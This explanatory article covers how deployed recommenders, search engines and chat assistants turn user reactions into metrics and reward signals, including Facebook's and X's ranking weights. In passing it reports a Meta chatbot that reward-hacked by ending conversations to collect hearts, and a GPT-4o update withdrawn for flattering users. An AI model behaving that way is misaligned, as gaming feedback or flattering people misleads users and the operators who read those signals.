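# Turning User Feedback into Metrics and Learning Signals for Deployed Machine-Learning Systems

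## What user feedback is and how a deployed system learns from it

User feedback is anything users do that gives evidence about how good a system's output was. Recommenders, search engines and chat assistants collect it, and their operators use it to compare versions of the system and train new ones.

Suppose someone asks an assistant for a pasta recipe and gets one with cream and bacon. They might press the thumbs-up button, copy the list of ingredients, reply "I meant something vegan", or close the window without responding. Each reaction gives the operator some information but has more than one possible explanation.

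| Reaction | Kind | One explanation | Another explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thumbs-up | Explicit | The recipe looks good | The user liked the friendly tone |
| Copying the ingredients | Implicit | The user plans to cook it | The user wants to paste it elsewhere and ask for a better one |
| "I meant something vegan" | Implicit | The reply missed the point | The reply was fair and the request was vague |
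| Silence | Implicit, if it counts at all | The recipe was useless | The user has gone to cook it |

Explicit feedback is a reaction the user gives to judge the output, such as a thumbs-up, a star rating or a report. Implicit feedback is behaviour from which someone else infers a judgement. Researchers distinguish the two differently. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls a heart emoji on a chatbot's message an implicit signal, although tapping it is plainly a judgement of the message.

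A signal is one recorded kind of reaction, before anyone combines it with others. A metric is a number that a team computes from signals to compare versions of the system, such as copies per hundred recipes. The team cares about whether people got a dinner they liked, but it cannot observe that, so it uses copies as a proxy, a measurable quantity that takes the place of the one that matters.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, write the gap as an equation. Let Y\* be 1 if the user liked the reply, T be 1 if the user is someone who would act on liking it, and Y be 1 if the log shows a copy. Then

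Y = Y\* × T

and the operator sees only Y. Suppose 20 of every 100 readers copy reply A, and 20 of every 100 copy reply B. Reply A pleased 80 readers, a quarter of whom copied it; reply B pleased 40, half of whom did. The two logs look identical, yet among the 80 silent readers of each reply, 60 liked A and only 20 liked B. The probability that a user would react at all is a propensity (the word also covers the probability that the system showed an item, or that the user saw it). Propensities vary with the task: as Wang and colleagues point out, people copy good factual answers and rarely copy conversation, however much they enjoy it. The result is selection bias, error that arises because the recorded reactions are not a fair sample of all outputs or users.

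The policy is the rule or model that chooses what the system shows or says. In a chat assistant, it is the language model. During training, a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase a number called the reward. Users do not react to most replies, and they have not seen the new ones that the model generates during training. So teams often train a second model, the reward model, to predict how good an output is, and use its prediction as the reward.

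### Users and paid annotators

Much of the human judgement that goes into language models comes from paid contractors rather than users. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, OpenAI hired and screened about 40 contractors, gave them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Each contractor ranked four to nine replies to a prompt, and pairs of contractors agreed about 73% of the time. Such work has since become an industry. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes a smaller contract as costing around $500,000, with data delivered weekly for six weeks.

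Annotators have some advantages over users. They see several replies side by side, while a user normally sees one. They can judge an output that no user has reacted to, or that the company has not released. The company can also instruct them to check facts the user had no reason to doubt, and to mark down a reply that pleased the user by helping with something harmful.

Contractors who judge a model's answers don't know the user's purpose. The InstructGPT paper acknowledges that its contractors did not write the prompts, so they could misunderstand what the writer meant, and that they could not see how the writer would use the answer. By contrast, a user who asks for a recipe knows who is coming to dinner and later learns whether the sauce worked.

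Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tried to measure what that private knowledge adds. They took 1,000 cases from real conversations in which a user had complained, corrected the model or asked again, and had two models revise the criticised reply, once with the user's comment and once without. The larger model resolved the complaint 89% of the time with the comment and 70% without it; the smaller model did so 53% and 26% of the time. This test favours the revisions made with feedback, because it measures whether each revision dealt with a comment that was provided for only one of them. The automatic grader also agreed poorly with human checkers on these conversations (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). On replies that the researchers had broken on purpose, where the right fix was known, agreement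 was 0.81 and feedback still helped, by 9 percentage points for the larger model and 35 for the smaller.

A strong AI judge outside the conversation often failed to recognize which revision had fixed the user's problem. In real conversations where the grader found that only the revision made with feedback had fixed it, the judge preferred that revision in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. The result applies to human annotators only by analogy, but they also don't know what the user knows.

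A user's private knowledge may also apply only to that user. In the vegan pasta example from the same paper, the correction is right for one user but should not be applied to everyone who asks for pasta. A model that sorted the comments judged that only 47.9% of them should apply to all users asking the same question.

Neither paid annotators nor the users who give feedback represent people in general. InstructGPT's contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they followed OpenAI's idea of a good answer. Few users give feedback, and those who do are volunteers. Some products now show a user two replies and ask which is better, as ChatGPT did with Lambert. The user can then compare replies as an annotator would, but with their own reason for asking. However, they can also reward replies that agree with what they wrote in the prompt. Lambert lists as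 an open question whether the same person should write the prompt and judge the replies.

### The loop

A deployed system learns from feedback in a repeating cycle. The policy shows an output, and the product records what the user saw and did. The team interprets the record, for instance by counting a heart as 1 and no heart as 0, and corrects for known distortions, such as low propensities for some kinds of reply. It then trains the policy, directly or through a reward model, and tests the new version, usually with an A/B test, which assigns users at random to two versions and compares the outcomes. If the new version passes, the team releases it, and the next round of records comes from that version.

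Han and colleagues took Meta's chatbot through these steps. Users could press and hold a message to add a heart, and they did this on about 0.1% of messages. The team chose hearts over thumbs because hearts correlated more strongly with people still using the product in their second week. It trained a reward model on a million examples, combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested the resulting models on live users. The team did little at the correcting step. Users seldom reward a refusal, even an appropriate one, and a filter meant to remove such cases from the data barely helped, so the team kept them and relied on the safety reward to compensate. The speed of the loop varies widely between companies; Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has completed it within hours.

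This differs from ordinary supervised learning, where the inputs and correct answers are fixed before training starts. Here the policy determines which outputs get judged. *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (Joachims, 2002) demonstrates the effect on a university search engine. Over about 1,400 queries, three ranking methods that people judged to be substantially different in quality drew clicks at almost the same average position (6.26, 6.18 and 6.04). Users clicked the most promising links among those they looked at, and a much better page far down the list got no click because nobody saw it.

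A system can get stuck on the worse option this way. Suppose recipe A pleases 50% of users and recipe B pleases 60%. The assistant shows each one ten times and, by chance, A gets six thumbs-up and B gets four. If it then shows only A, its estimate for A will settle near 50%, still above the 40% recorded for B. More ratings of A will not fix the mistake, because the assistant collects no new ratings of B.

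Updates also change the data that comes later. If training on copies makes the assistant's replies more like lists, next month's log will contain reactions to lists from whichever users stayed. Old judgements then describe outputs the system no longer produces, so teams want on-policy data, which is data produced by the version of the model being trained. Lambert notes that in practice, people who collect preferences use the term more loosely, for data from the current family of models.

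### From search queries to chatbots

The idea is older than the web. Maron and Kuhns suggested in 1960 that a retrieval system could add related terms to a query, and in 1965 Rocchio published experiments in revising queries. The textbook *Modern Information Retrieval* describes the original form of relevance feedback, in which the user picks out a few relevant documents and the system rewrites the query using their features, then runs the search again to improve the results of that one search.

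Recommender systems used one person's reactions to recommend items to other people. The developers of Tapestry, an early recommender, coined the term collaborative filtering for this in the early 1990s. These systems needed ratings, but rating takes effort and mostly benefits other people. *Implicit Rating and Filtering* (Nichols, 1997) reviewed the alternative of inferring ratings from behaviour. Stevens had recorded whether people read, saved or replied to items in 1992, and Morita and Shinoda had measured how long people spent reading in 1994. By 1997 the GroupLens project, which recommended news postings, reported that predictions from reading time were nearly as accurate as predictions from numerical ratings. Nichols was cautious about this result because GroupLens had timed people who were also giving ratings, and people may read differently when they aren't rating.

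Search engines had plenty of clicks, and in 2002 Joachims proposed a defensible way to interpret them. If a user reads from the top and clicks links 1, 3 and 7, they passed over link 2 before choosing 3. The clicks are therefore evidence that link 3 is better than 2, and that link 7 is better than 2, 4, 5 and 6, but they don't show whether any of these links is good. Joachims trained a ranking function to put as few of these pairs as possible in the wrong order. Radlinski and Joachims extended the method in *Query Chains* (2005) to sequences of reworded searches, an early form of corrections like "I meant something vegan".

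Television posed a different problem, because a set can be on while the viewer is asleep. Hu, Koren and Volinsky, in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (2008), separated what a user seems to prefer from how confident the system should be about it. Any viewing counts as a preference of 1 and none as 0, with a confidence weight of c = 1 + αr, where r is the number of times the user watched the show and α was 40 in their experiments. Watching 70% of an episode (r = 0.7) gives a weight of 29 and watching twice gives 81. Never watching gives a weight of only 1, so it is treated as weak evidence of dislike.

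Reward models in their present form owe much to Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Contractors compared pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a video game. The reward model learned scores such that

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

where R is a clip's total predicted reward, so a lead of one point means a 73% chance of being preferred. The policy trained against those scores while new clips from it went back to the contractors, and this fresh feedback kept the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

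InstructGPT extended the method to general instructions in 2022. Most of its prompts came from OpenAI's customers, but contractors judged the outputs. In 2025, Han and colleagues at Meta used both prompts and judgments from users.

### Evidence of value and value itself

The main difficulty is that training treats a user's reaction as value, when it is only evidence of value. An analyst who sees a thumbs-up can ask why the user gave it, but a training algorithm receives only a number and makes no distinction between ways of raising it. Suppose 4% of users give the recipe a thumbs-up, and 5% do when the reply opens by praising their taste. The praise raises the reward by a quarter without making the recipe any better.

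Sometimes sincere feedback rewards the wrong behavior. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two large collections of chat logs and found that prompts leading to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. When they read the conversations, they saw users praising the model for complying with improper requests, sometimes to encourage it to do more. OpenAI had a milder, related problem in April 2025, when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter its users.

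Han and colleagues state that hearts are a proxy and that they do not claim to optimise true satisfaction. The version of their model trained hardest on hearts began closing conversations for no reason, with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because users often leave a heart as they end a conversation on a warm note. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward in a way its designers did not want.

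## Choosing which signals to collect and what to record

A product can record dozens of kinds of reaction, and a team has to decide which ones to learn from. Han and colleagues looked for a signal that was plentiful, rose and fell with long-term satisfaction, and was easy to read as good or bad. One signal is unlikely to meet all three criteria, because explicit feedback is rare and implicit feedback is harder to interpret. Scale also matters, since a product that sends 10,000 replies a day would collect ten hearts a day if they were as rare as they were at Meta.

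### The main signals

In *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025), 372 developers at Google rated about 200 (0.6%) of the roughly 36,000 turns in their conversations with a coding assistant over nine weeks. Written feedback is also uncommon. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites WildFeedback, a dataset in which 38,992 of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations (about 3.8%) contain any.

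People who have agreed to give feedback give far more of it. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) describes a small deployment of a genetics assistant in which 11 participants sent in 96 feedback forms for 111 conversations.

Some reactions are frequent because they are part of using the product. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) reports that programmers accept about 30% of the code suggestions they see in JetBrains's editors, and *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (2025) reports 38% at Google. Cursor reports that developers merged 59% to 67% of the pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) that its cloud agents opened in June 2026.

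| Signal | What it is evidence of | How common it is | What else could cause it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | The reply was better or worse than the user expected | 0.6% of turns in Nam and colleagues | The user was judging the tone, or encouraging an improper answer |
| Emoji reaction | The user enjoyed the reply | 0.1% of messages in Han and colleagues | The user was saying a warm goodbye |
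| Side-by-side choice | One reply suited the user better than the other | As often as the operator asks and the user answers | The user picked the longer reply, or the one that agreed with them |
| Survey | The user was satisfied with an answer or a session | 96 forms for 111 conversations among committed participants | Only people with strong opinions answered |
| Report | The output was harmful, illegal or broken | — | The user disagreed with it, or found no other way to complain |
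| Click | The link looked worth opening | Routine in search | The answer above the link was incomplete |
| Viewing time | The user was reading | Available for every view | The text was confusing, or the user had left the room |
| Copying | The user had a use for the text | Common for factual answers, rare in conversation | The user wanted another assistant to fix it |
| Regenerating | The first reply was not good enough | — | The user was curious about other versions |
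| Rephrasing | The reply missed the point | Written feedback of all kinds: 3.8% of conversations in WildFeedback | The request was vague, or the user had a new idea |
| Accepting a suggestion | It looked useful at that moment | 30% to 38% of the code suggestions that programmers see | It was short, or quick to accept and then repair |
| Keeping an edit | It still did its job later | Developers merged 59% to 67% of pull requests from Cursor's cloud agents | Nobody had looked at it since |
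| Returning next day | The product was worth coming back to | Available for every account | Habit, a deadline, or an employer who pays for no alternative |

Companies rarely publish how often people report or regenerate a reply, hence the dashes.

The balance between praise and complaint depends a lot on how people give feedback. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that 73% to 76% of thumbs ratings on Anthropic's assistant Claude were positive in October and November 2024. In the messages that Nam and colleagues studied, about 7% of turns had a negative tone and 1% a positive one. This makes sense because a user who types a complaint may get a better answer, while one who types praise gets nothing. For *ThoughtTrace* (2026), researchers asked people to write down what they thought of each reply, and 69% to 76% of the reactions were affirmations, depending on the topic. These figures come from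 different products and users, but a team that replaced its thumbs ratings with written comments could see measured satisfaction fall sharply without any change in the model.

Teams read the same behaviour in opposite ways. *TRACE* (2026), which describes a method for diagnosing AI agents' failures, treats an abrupt end to a session as full-weight evidence of dissatisfaction and a sudden change of topic as a hint that the user gave up. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz of Cursor call moving on to the next feature a strong sign that the agent did its job, and they take a pasted error trace as a sign that it didn't. Both readings may be right for their own products. A programmer who starts on the next feature probably has working code, but a customer who stops asking about a refund may have lost patience.

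*Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a model wrongly classified a user's message as dissatisfied. The study used 107 ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. In one, a user followed an explanation of a search function by pasting a line of code. When GPT-5.1 was shown the preceding reply along with this message, it classified the message as dissatisfied, probably because the topic seemed to change abruptly, but the user had not marked that reply.

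Even a well-established signal can change meaning when the product changes. Search engines have long counted more than 30 seconds on a page as a sign that the page was useful. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, point out that this no longer works for judging an AI summary shown above the links. The user may be reading the page because the summary failed, or because it made them curious. The researchers placed a five-point survey under the summaries of a commercial search engine and collected 6,589 searches with both a rating and a log of what was on screen, what the user clicked and when. A team can use a small sample like this to check how it interprets the signals it collects from everyone.

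Whether a developer accepts a suggestion depends on the developer as well as the code. In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026), accepted suggestions tended to involve developers and projects with a history of accepting them. Cursor found that junior developers are more likely to accept its autocomplete suggestions, while senior developers are more likely to accept code from its agents. A change in who uses the product could therefore change the acceptance rate even if the quality of the suggestions stayed the same.

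Acceptance rate also favours suggestions that are easy to accept. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company first tuned its Copilot assistant for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts the characters that developers accept and leave in place. Heule and Katz use a similar measure called Keep Rate, the fraction of an agent's changes that remain in the user's code after fixed intervals. Retention is better evidence than acceptance as long as somebody reads the code. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, the share of Cursor's developers who let agents commit code without a manual step rose from 10% to around 40% in a month. Some of that code may remain only because nobody has noticed its faults.

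Most participants in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) preferred thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to the alternatives. A text link was easier to miss, five stars had more levels than necessary, and some people couldn't tell how a flag beside the thumbs differed from a thumbs-down. But some who imagined a harmful reply skipped the thumbs and looked for a more serious option, especially if they thought the thumbs only counted votes. A team that wants to hear about harm should offer a separate, clearly named way to report it.

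### Treating a reaction as evidence

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose a general way to interpret feedback. They treat it as a choice, so that what a person did is informative because of what they could have done instead. Their examples come from robotics. Someone who switches off a robot could have let it continue, so the robot should infer that stopping was better than whatever it was about to do. They write the probability of choosing reaction c as

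P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over every reaction c′ in C, the set of available reactions. The function r gives the value that the person places on an outcome, and ψ(c) is the outcome that reaction c stands for. The number β describes how reliably people choose the best option. At β = 0 they choose at random and their choice carries no information. For two replies and β = 1, this is the formula from Christiano and colleagues' reward model, where a one-point lead gives a 73% chance of being preferred; at β = 3 the chance is 95%.

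In a side-by-side choice, each option stands for the reply shown. What a thumbs-up or thumbs-down stands for is less obvious. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded or punished a learner based on how well it did relative to their expectations. They therefore let a reward stand for what the robot did and a punishment for what the person had expected it to do. On this reading, a thumbs-down means "worse than I expected" rather than "bad", so ratings of an unchanged assistant could fall as its users get used to better assistants.

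A user's choice of which kind of feedback to give is also informative. A user who types "I meant something vegan" instead of closing the window probably thinks the recipe is worth fixing. However, the analyst has to guess which options the user had in mind, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to wrong conclusions. Their formula also has no term for effort. If the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are hidden in a menu, the team learns very little from a user who doesn't click them.

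In practice, a team can simplify this to two states, satisfied and dissatisfied, and estimate from a survey how often people in each state react in a given way. Suppose 30% of dissatisfied users rephrase their request and 5% of satisfied users do. If 30% of users are dissatisfied to begin with, then out of every 1,000:

- 300 are dissatisfied, and 90 of them rephrase
- 700 are satisfied, and 35 of them rephrase

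So 125 people rephrase, and 90 of them (72%) are dissatisfied. Of the 875 who don't rephrase, 210 (24%) are dissatisfied. Seeing a rephrased request raises the probability of dissatisfaction from 30% to 72%, while not seeing one lowers it only to 24%.

The probability that a rephrased request indicates dissatisfaction depends on how common dissatisfaction is to begin with. In the conversations that Saito and colleagues studied, 17.8% of user messages followed a reply that the user had marked as dissatisfying. With that starting rate instead of 30%, the probability is 57%. A team that copies a threshold from another product may therefore classify many satisfied users as dissatisfied.

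The calculation also works with several signals. A dissatisfied user is six times as likely to rephrase a request as a satisfied one, so rephrasing multiplies the odds of dissatisfaction by six, from 3:7 to 18:7. If a dissatisfied user were also three times as likely to regenerate a reply, seeing both reactions would raise the odds to 54:7, a probability of 89%. But this assumes that the two reactions are independent given whether the user is satisfied. Someone who regenerates a reply and then rephrases the request may be reacting to the same fault both times, and multiplying would count it twice.

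### Why users give so little detail

A rephrased request suggests something went wrong, but it often doesn't show what. Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 people about how they correct conversational agents. Eleven of them were experienced at using the agents for complex tasks. Most of these experienced users said they often just asked again, one of them "out of sheer laziness". Others started a new chat or did the work themselves. Several of the five less experienced people had not known they could give feedback.

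The researchers grouped the obstacles into four barriers. The first is a loss of common ground, where the agent drifts from the goal and the user gives up on steering it back. The second is the effort of verification, since users have to check the sources of an agent that invents them, and people short of time skip the check. Third, users have trouble describing a fault, and the agent seldom asks a question that would help. Fourth, users give too little information, with messages such as "try again".

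To test whether a different interface would help, the team built FeedbackGPT, which looked like ChatGPT and used GPT-4o with its default instructions in the main chat. Users could highlight a passage and comment on it, undo a step, or compare two versions side by side. In a separate panel, the model asked questions to turn a vague complaint into a specific instruction. Users could also reuse instructions, get advice on a draft message, and see an explanation of how the model had interpreted their feedback.

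Twenty people used both systems in random order, for at least 20 minutes each, on writing tasks that drew on their own experience. With FeedbackGPT, the share of feedback messages that referred to the goal rose from 32% to 58%, and the share that specified what to change rose from 66% to 91%. Average message length rose from 242 to 585 characters. Clarity did not improve significantly (78% to 85%), and people still wrote unclear messages such as "Need one more version".

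Participants especially credited the inline comments and clarifying questions, but the experiment tested all the controls together and cannot separate their effects. The better feedback also took more effort. Nine of the 20 participants felt that the burden of giving the right feedback was still on them, and participants rated the two systems' outputs almost equally, at 3.91 and 3.87 out of 5. Because the tasks required revisions and the participants were volunteers, the study measured the quality of feedback from people already giving it, not how many ordinary users would open the comment tool.

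### The record to keep

A user's reaction is of little use unless the team can reconstruct the situation that produced it. A record for the recipe assistant might look like this.

| Field | Example | Why the team needs it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Context | The request, earlier messages, the operator's instructions, language and device | The same recipe may suit one request and not another |
| Output | The full reply as it appeared on screen | Training needs the exact text |
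| Alternatives | A tomato recipe that the system considered but did not show | The user could not react to it |
| Probability of showing each | Cream and bacon 0.8, tomato 0.2 | Analysts can correct for the system's own choices |
| Versions | The model, instructions and ranking rule in use | Old reactions may not apply to the new system |
| Times | Reply at 18:02:10, copy at 18:02:41, next message at 18:05:00 | The order and delay help to interpret each reaction |
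| Visibility | Reply on screen for 31 seconds, thumbs visible | The user must have had the chance to react |
| Reaction | Copied: yes. Thumbs: missing | This is the signal itself |

The team should save the probabilities when the system chooses, because the team may be unable to recompute them after an update. A language model that writes a single reply doesn't choose from a short list, but its reply still has a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (the small pieces of text it generates one after another). This product is tiny for a long reply, so teams normally store its logarithm, along with settings that affect how randomly the model picks tokens.

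Suggestions that users never saw belong in the log too. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* reports that JetBrains shows only a third of the completions that still fit the code by the time they are ready. Out of 300 such completions, programmers see about 100 and accept about 30. If a stricter filter showed only 50 and programmers accepted 20, the acceptance rate would rise from 30% to 40%. In a log of only the displayed suggestions, this would look like an improvement, even though programmers would get a third fewer suggestions that they want.

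Some reactions arrive late. The team cannot know whether a user returned the next day until that day is over, or whether an edit lasted a month until the month has passed. Each output therefore needs an identifier so that later events can be linked to it, and the signal's value is unknown until the waiting period ends.

The log should also record an unused thumbs control as a missing rating, not a negative one. Suppose users rate 60 of 10,000 replies, 45 with a thumbs-up and 15 with a thumbs-down. A team that stores silence as disapproval would have 9,955 negative examples, only 15 of them actual thumbs-down ratings. Now suppose that 0.6% of satisfied users and 0.4% of dissatisfied users press either button. By the same calculation as before, silence raises the probability of dissatisfaction from 30% to 30.04%, so it is practically no evidence. The absence of a reaction is rarely informative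 unless that reaction is common, as it was in the rephrasing example.

It helps to have separate codes for "visible but not pressed", "not visible" and "not yet known". The team can then decide later whether to treat some missing responses as evidence, but it can't tell the three cases apart if they were all logged as 0. Han and colleagues counted every message without a heart as 0, which suits a model that predicts hearts, provided nobody reads the 0 as "the user disliked this".

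### Consent and retention

*Who's in Charge?* reports that Anthropic keeps Claude conversations with thumbs feedback longer than ordinary ones, and its analysis covered every turn before the rated message. A user who rates a reply may be thinking only of that reply, so a product that saves the whole conversation should disclose this next to the button.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation covers any record that relates to an identifiable person. The operator needs a legal basis for collecting it, such as consent. It must tell people what it will use the data for and how long it will keep the data, or how it will decide how long. It may collect only what that purpose requires and must not keep the data in identifiable form longer than necessary. If the operator relies on consent, withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it.

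These duties are easier to meet if each record includes its permitted uses, a deletion date and a way to find all of that user's data. The team should also note which training runs used the record, because deleting it from the log does not remove its influence on models already trained on it.

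## Combining signals into a metric and checking what it measures

Once a team has a log of reactions, it needs a way to decide which of two versions did better. The usual method is to give each signal a weight and add up the results:

M = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x is how often users reacted in a certain way, for instance per 1,000 replies, and w is the weight, in points, that the team gives that reaction. Reactions that suggest dissatisfaction get negative weights. When a team compares versions, x is counted from the log. When a system chooses what to show next, nobody has reacted yet, so x is a model's estimate of how likely the user is to react that way.

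Suppose the recipe assistant has two versions, tested on similar users.

| Per 1,000 replies | Version A | Version B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thumbs-up | 20 | 26 |
| Thumbs-down | 5 | 6 |
| Rephrased requests | 40 | 60 |
| Score from thumbs alone | 15 | 20 |
| Score if a rephrased request costs 0.1 | 11 | 14 |
| Score if a rephrased request costs 0.5 | −5 | −10 |

On thumbs alone, B scores 20 and A scores 15. But B also led to 20 more rephrased requests than A. If each rephrased request subtracts w points, B's lead is 5 − 20w, so the two tie at w = 0.25 and A wins at any higher w.

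A weight of 0.25 means the team would accept four more rephrased requests in exchange for one more thumbs-up. The choice of weight depends partly on how often a rephrased request follows a bad reply, which a survey can measure (72% in the earlier example). It also depends on how many mildly annoyed users the team should accept for one delighted user, which is a value judgement that the survey can't settle.

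It's useful to work out the break-even weight before arguing about the exact one. If everyone on the team would set the penalty for a rephrased request between 0.5 and 1, A wins whichever of them is right.

### The weights Facebook and X have used

In January 2018, *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018) announced that Facebook's News Feed would favour posts that start conversations. Facebook measured the change's success with a weighted sum called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. According to internal documents described in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (Metz), a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, a reply to an event invitation 15, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare 30. A comment counted as significant if it had at least five different tokens (roughly, words), so an insult of that length was worth as much as 30 likes.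 Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

The team had a little over a month to choose these numbers. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful. It also analysed experiments in which some posts got extra likes or comments, and used them to predict how many more posts people would write as a result. The weights therefore partly reflected how well each reaction encouraged people to post, at a time when Facebook was worried that they were posting less. The weights sometimes departed from the survey results. For example, many people put a low value on having their posts reshared, but a reshare with enough text still got the full 30 points.

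The change worked by Facebook's own measures. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that tests in August 2018 showed a slower decline in comments and, mostly, more daily users. But many users Facebook surveyed that summer felt that their feeds had got worse. One Polish party's social media team told Facebook that the change had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%. That is the party's own estimate, and parties have reasons to blame Facebook for their tone, but the company heard similar complaints from Spain, Taiwan and India.

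A badly chosen weight can stay in use for years. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, report that Facebook counted every emoji reaction, including "angry", as five likes in 2017, four in 2018 and 1.5 in 2020. Mark Zuckerberg had encouraged users to press "angry" when they disliked something, but this made Facebook show them similar posts more often. In 2019 the company's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation and low-quality news. In September 2020 Facebook set the weight of "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two likes. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and were just as active as before.

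Public relations influenced the choice of zero. Metz quotes an internal document in which staff say they asked the communications team whether 0 or 0.5 would be more "externally defendable".

Facebook also had trouble demoting posts it considered harmful. It cut their scores in half, but scores had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred, while a few scored as high as a billion, and half a billion was still enough to put a post at the top of the feed. A team that penalises outputs by multiplying their scores by a fraction should cap the scores first.

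Twitter, now X, published the weights of its ranking formula in 2023 and has published more since. These weights apply to predicted probabilities of interactions, while MSI counted actual interactions.

| | Facebook, early 2018 | Twitter, 2023 | X, August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Like | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Comment or reply | 30 if long enough | 13.5, plus 75 if the author responds to it | 5, or 20 on a post by a mutual follow |
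| Ordinary reply, measured in likes | 30 | 27 | 10 |

The Twitter column follows the list in Social Media Today. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics described a version of the file in which a reply was worth 27 retweets rather than 13.5, so it helps to give a date when quoting these weights. X's January 2026 release described the structure of its new system but, as VentureBeat pointed out, left out the weights.

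X supplied the weights in August. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code, explains that a model makes about 60 predictions for each post and viewer, and the system multiplies each prediction by its weight and adds up the results. A like has a weight of 0.5, copying a link 20, and reporting a post −234. Rare actions get large weights partly because their probabilities are small. If a viewer has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 0.01% chance of reporting it, the like prediction adds 0.05 points and the report prediction subtracts about 0.023.

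An actual report doesn't take 234 points off the post, so the walk-through calls it a myth that one report cancels 468 likes, which many people had concluded from these numbers. But if the predictions are accurate and other reactions are equal, one expected report does offset 468 expected likes in the formula, whatever X's reason for choosing the numbers.

Replies caused X much the same trouble as comments had caused Facebook. 404 Media (2026) reported that X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, told users that the reply prediction was the largest cause of ragebait in their feeds. Bier said that giving replies much more weight on friends' posts had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. X changed what the signal measured by considering who was replying to whom, rather than lowering the weight of all replies.

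X is still changing the weights. Mick reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight for "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in the early December release, while the weight for a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708. Only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts, so the penalty fell from the equivalent of 86 likes to 79. X has also added labels for posts that fish for replies, which are meant to stop those posts earning reply points, though Mick couldn't confirm that X had switched on the last step.

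### Ways to choose the weights

The quickest way to set the weights is to ask people who know the product. A question such as "how many rephrased requests would you accept for one more thumbs-up?" works better than asking for a weight between 0 and 1, because it makes the trade-off explicit. If several people answer separately, the team can check whether the best-scoring version changes within the range of their answers. But experts can badly misjudge what a reaction indicates, as Facebook did with the angry emoji.

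A survey can correct some of these mistakes. The team asks a sample of users how satisfied they were with a particular reply, then finds the weights that best predict their answers from the logged reactions. The question should be about something the user has just seen, because people can value comments from close friends in general and still dislike a particular argument under a news story. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society told Metz that Facebook's research looked limited because the document didn't mention asking people about the content of posts.

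Regression on later outcomes needs no survey. The team fits an equation that uses, for instance, a person's reactions this week to predict whether they will still use the product in a month. The equation's coefficients become the weights. This takes little effort, and there is plenty of data, but the coefficients may reflect what kind of user stays rather than what makes users stay.

Past experiments are better evidence. Each old A/B test shows how much a product change moved each signal and, if the test ran long enough, how much it moved the later outcome. The team then looks for signal weights that would have predicted the later outcomes. Few companies have the large, representative set of long tests this requires. Platforms with over 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026),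 but most are short.

With the last three methods, the team still has to decide what the weights should predict. Weights fitted to today's satisfaction may differ a lot from weights fitted to next month's subscriptions.

### Inferring a hidden value from many signals

A weighted sum gives a reaction the same number of points whatever else the user did. A reply to a post probably means one thing if the user also shared the post and another if they muted its author. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, replace the sum with a probability. They let V be 1 if the user values an item and 0 otherwise, and score the item by

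P(V = 1 | everything the user did)

Nobody observes V, so the method needs one reaction, called the anchor, whose meaning the designers are willing to assume. Milli and colleagues, who worked with Twitter, used clicks on "See less often" as the anchor and assumed that a user who clicked it on a post almost certainly didn't value that post.

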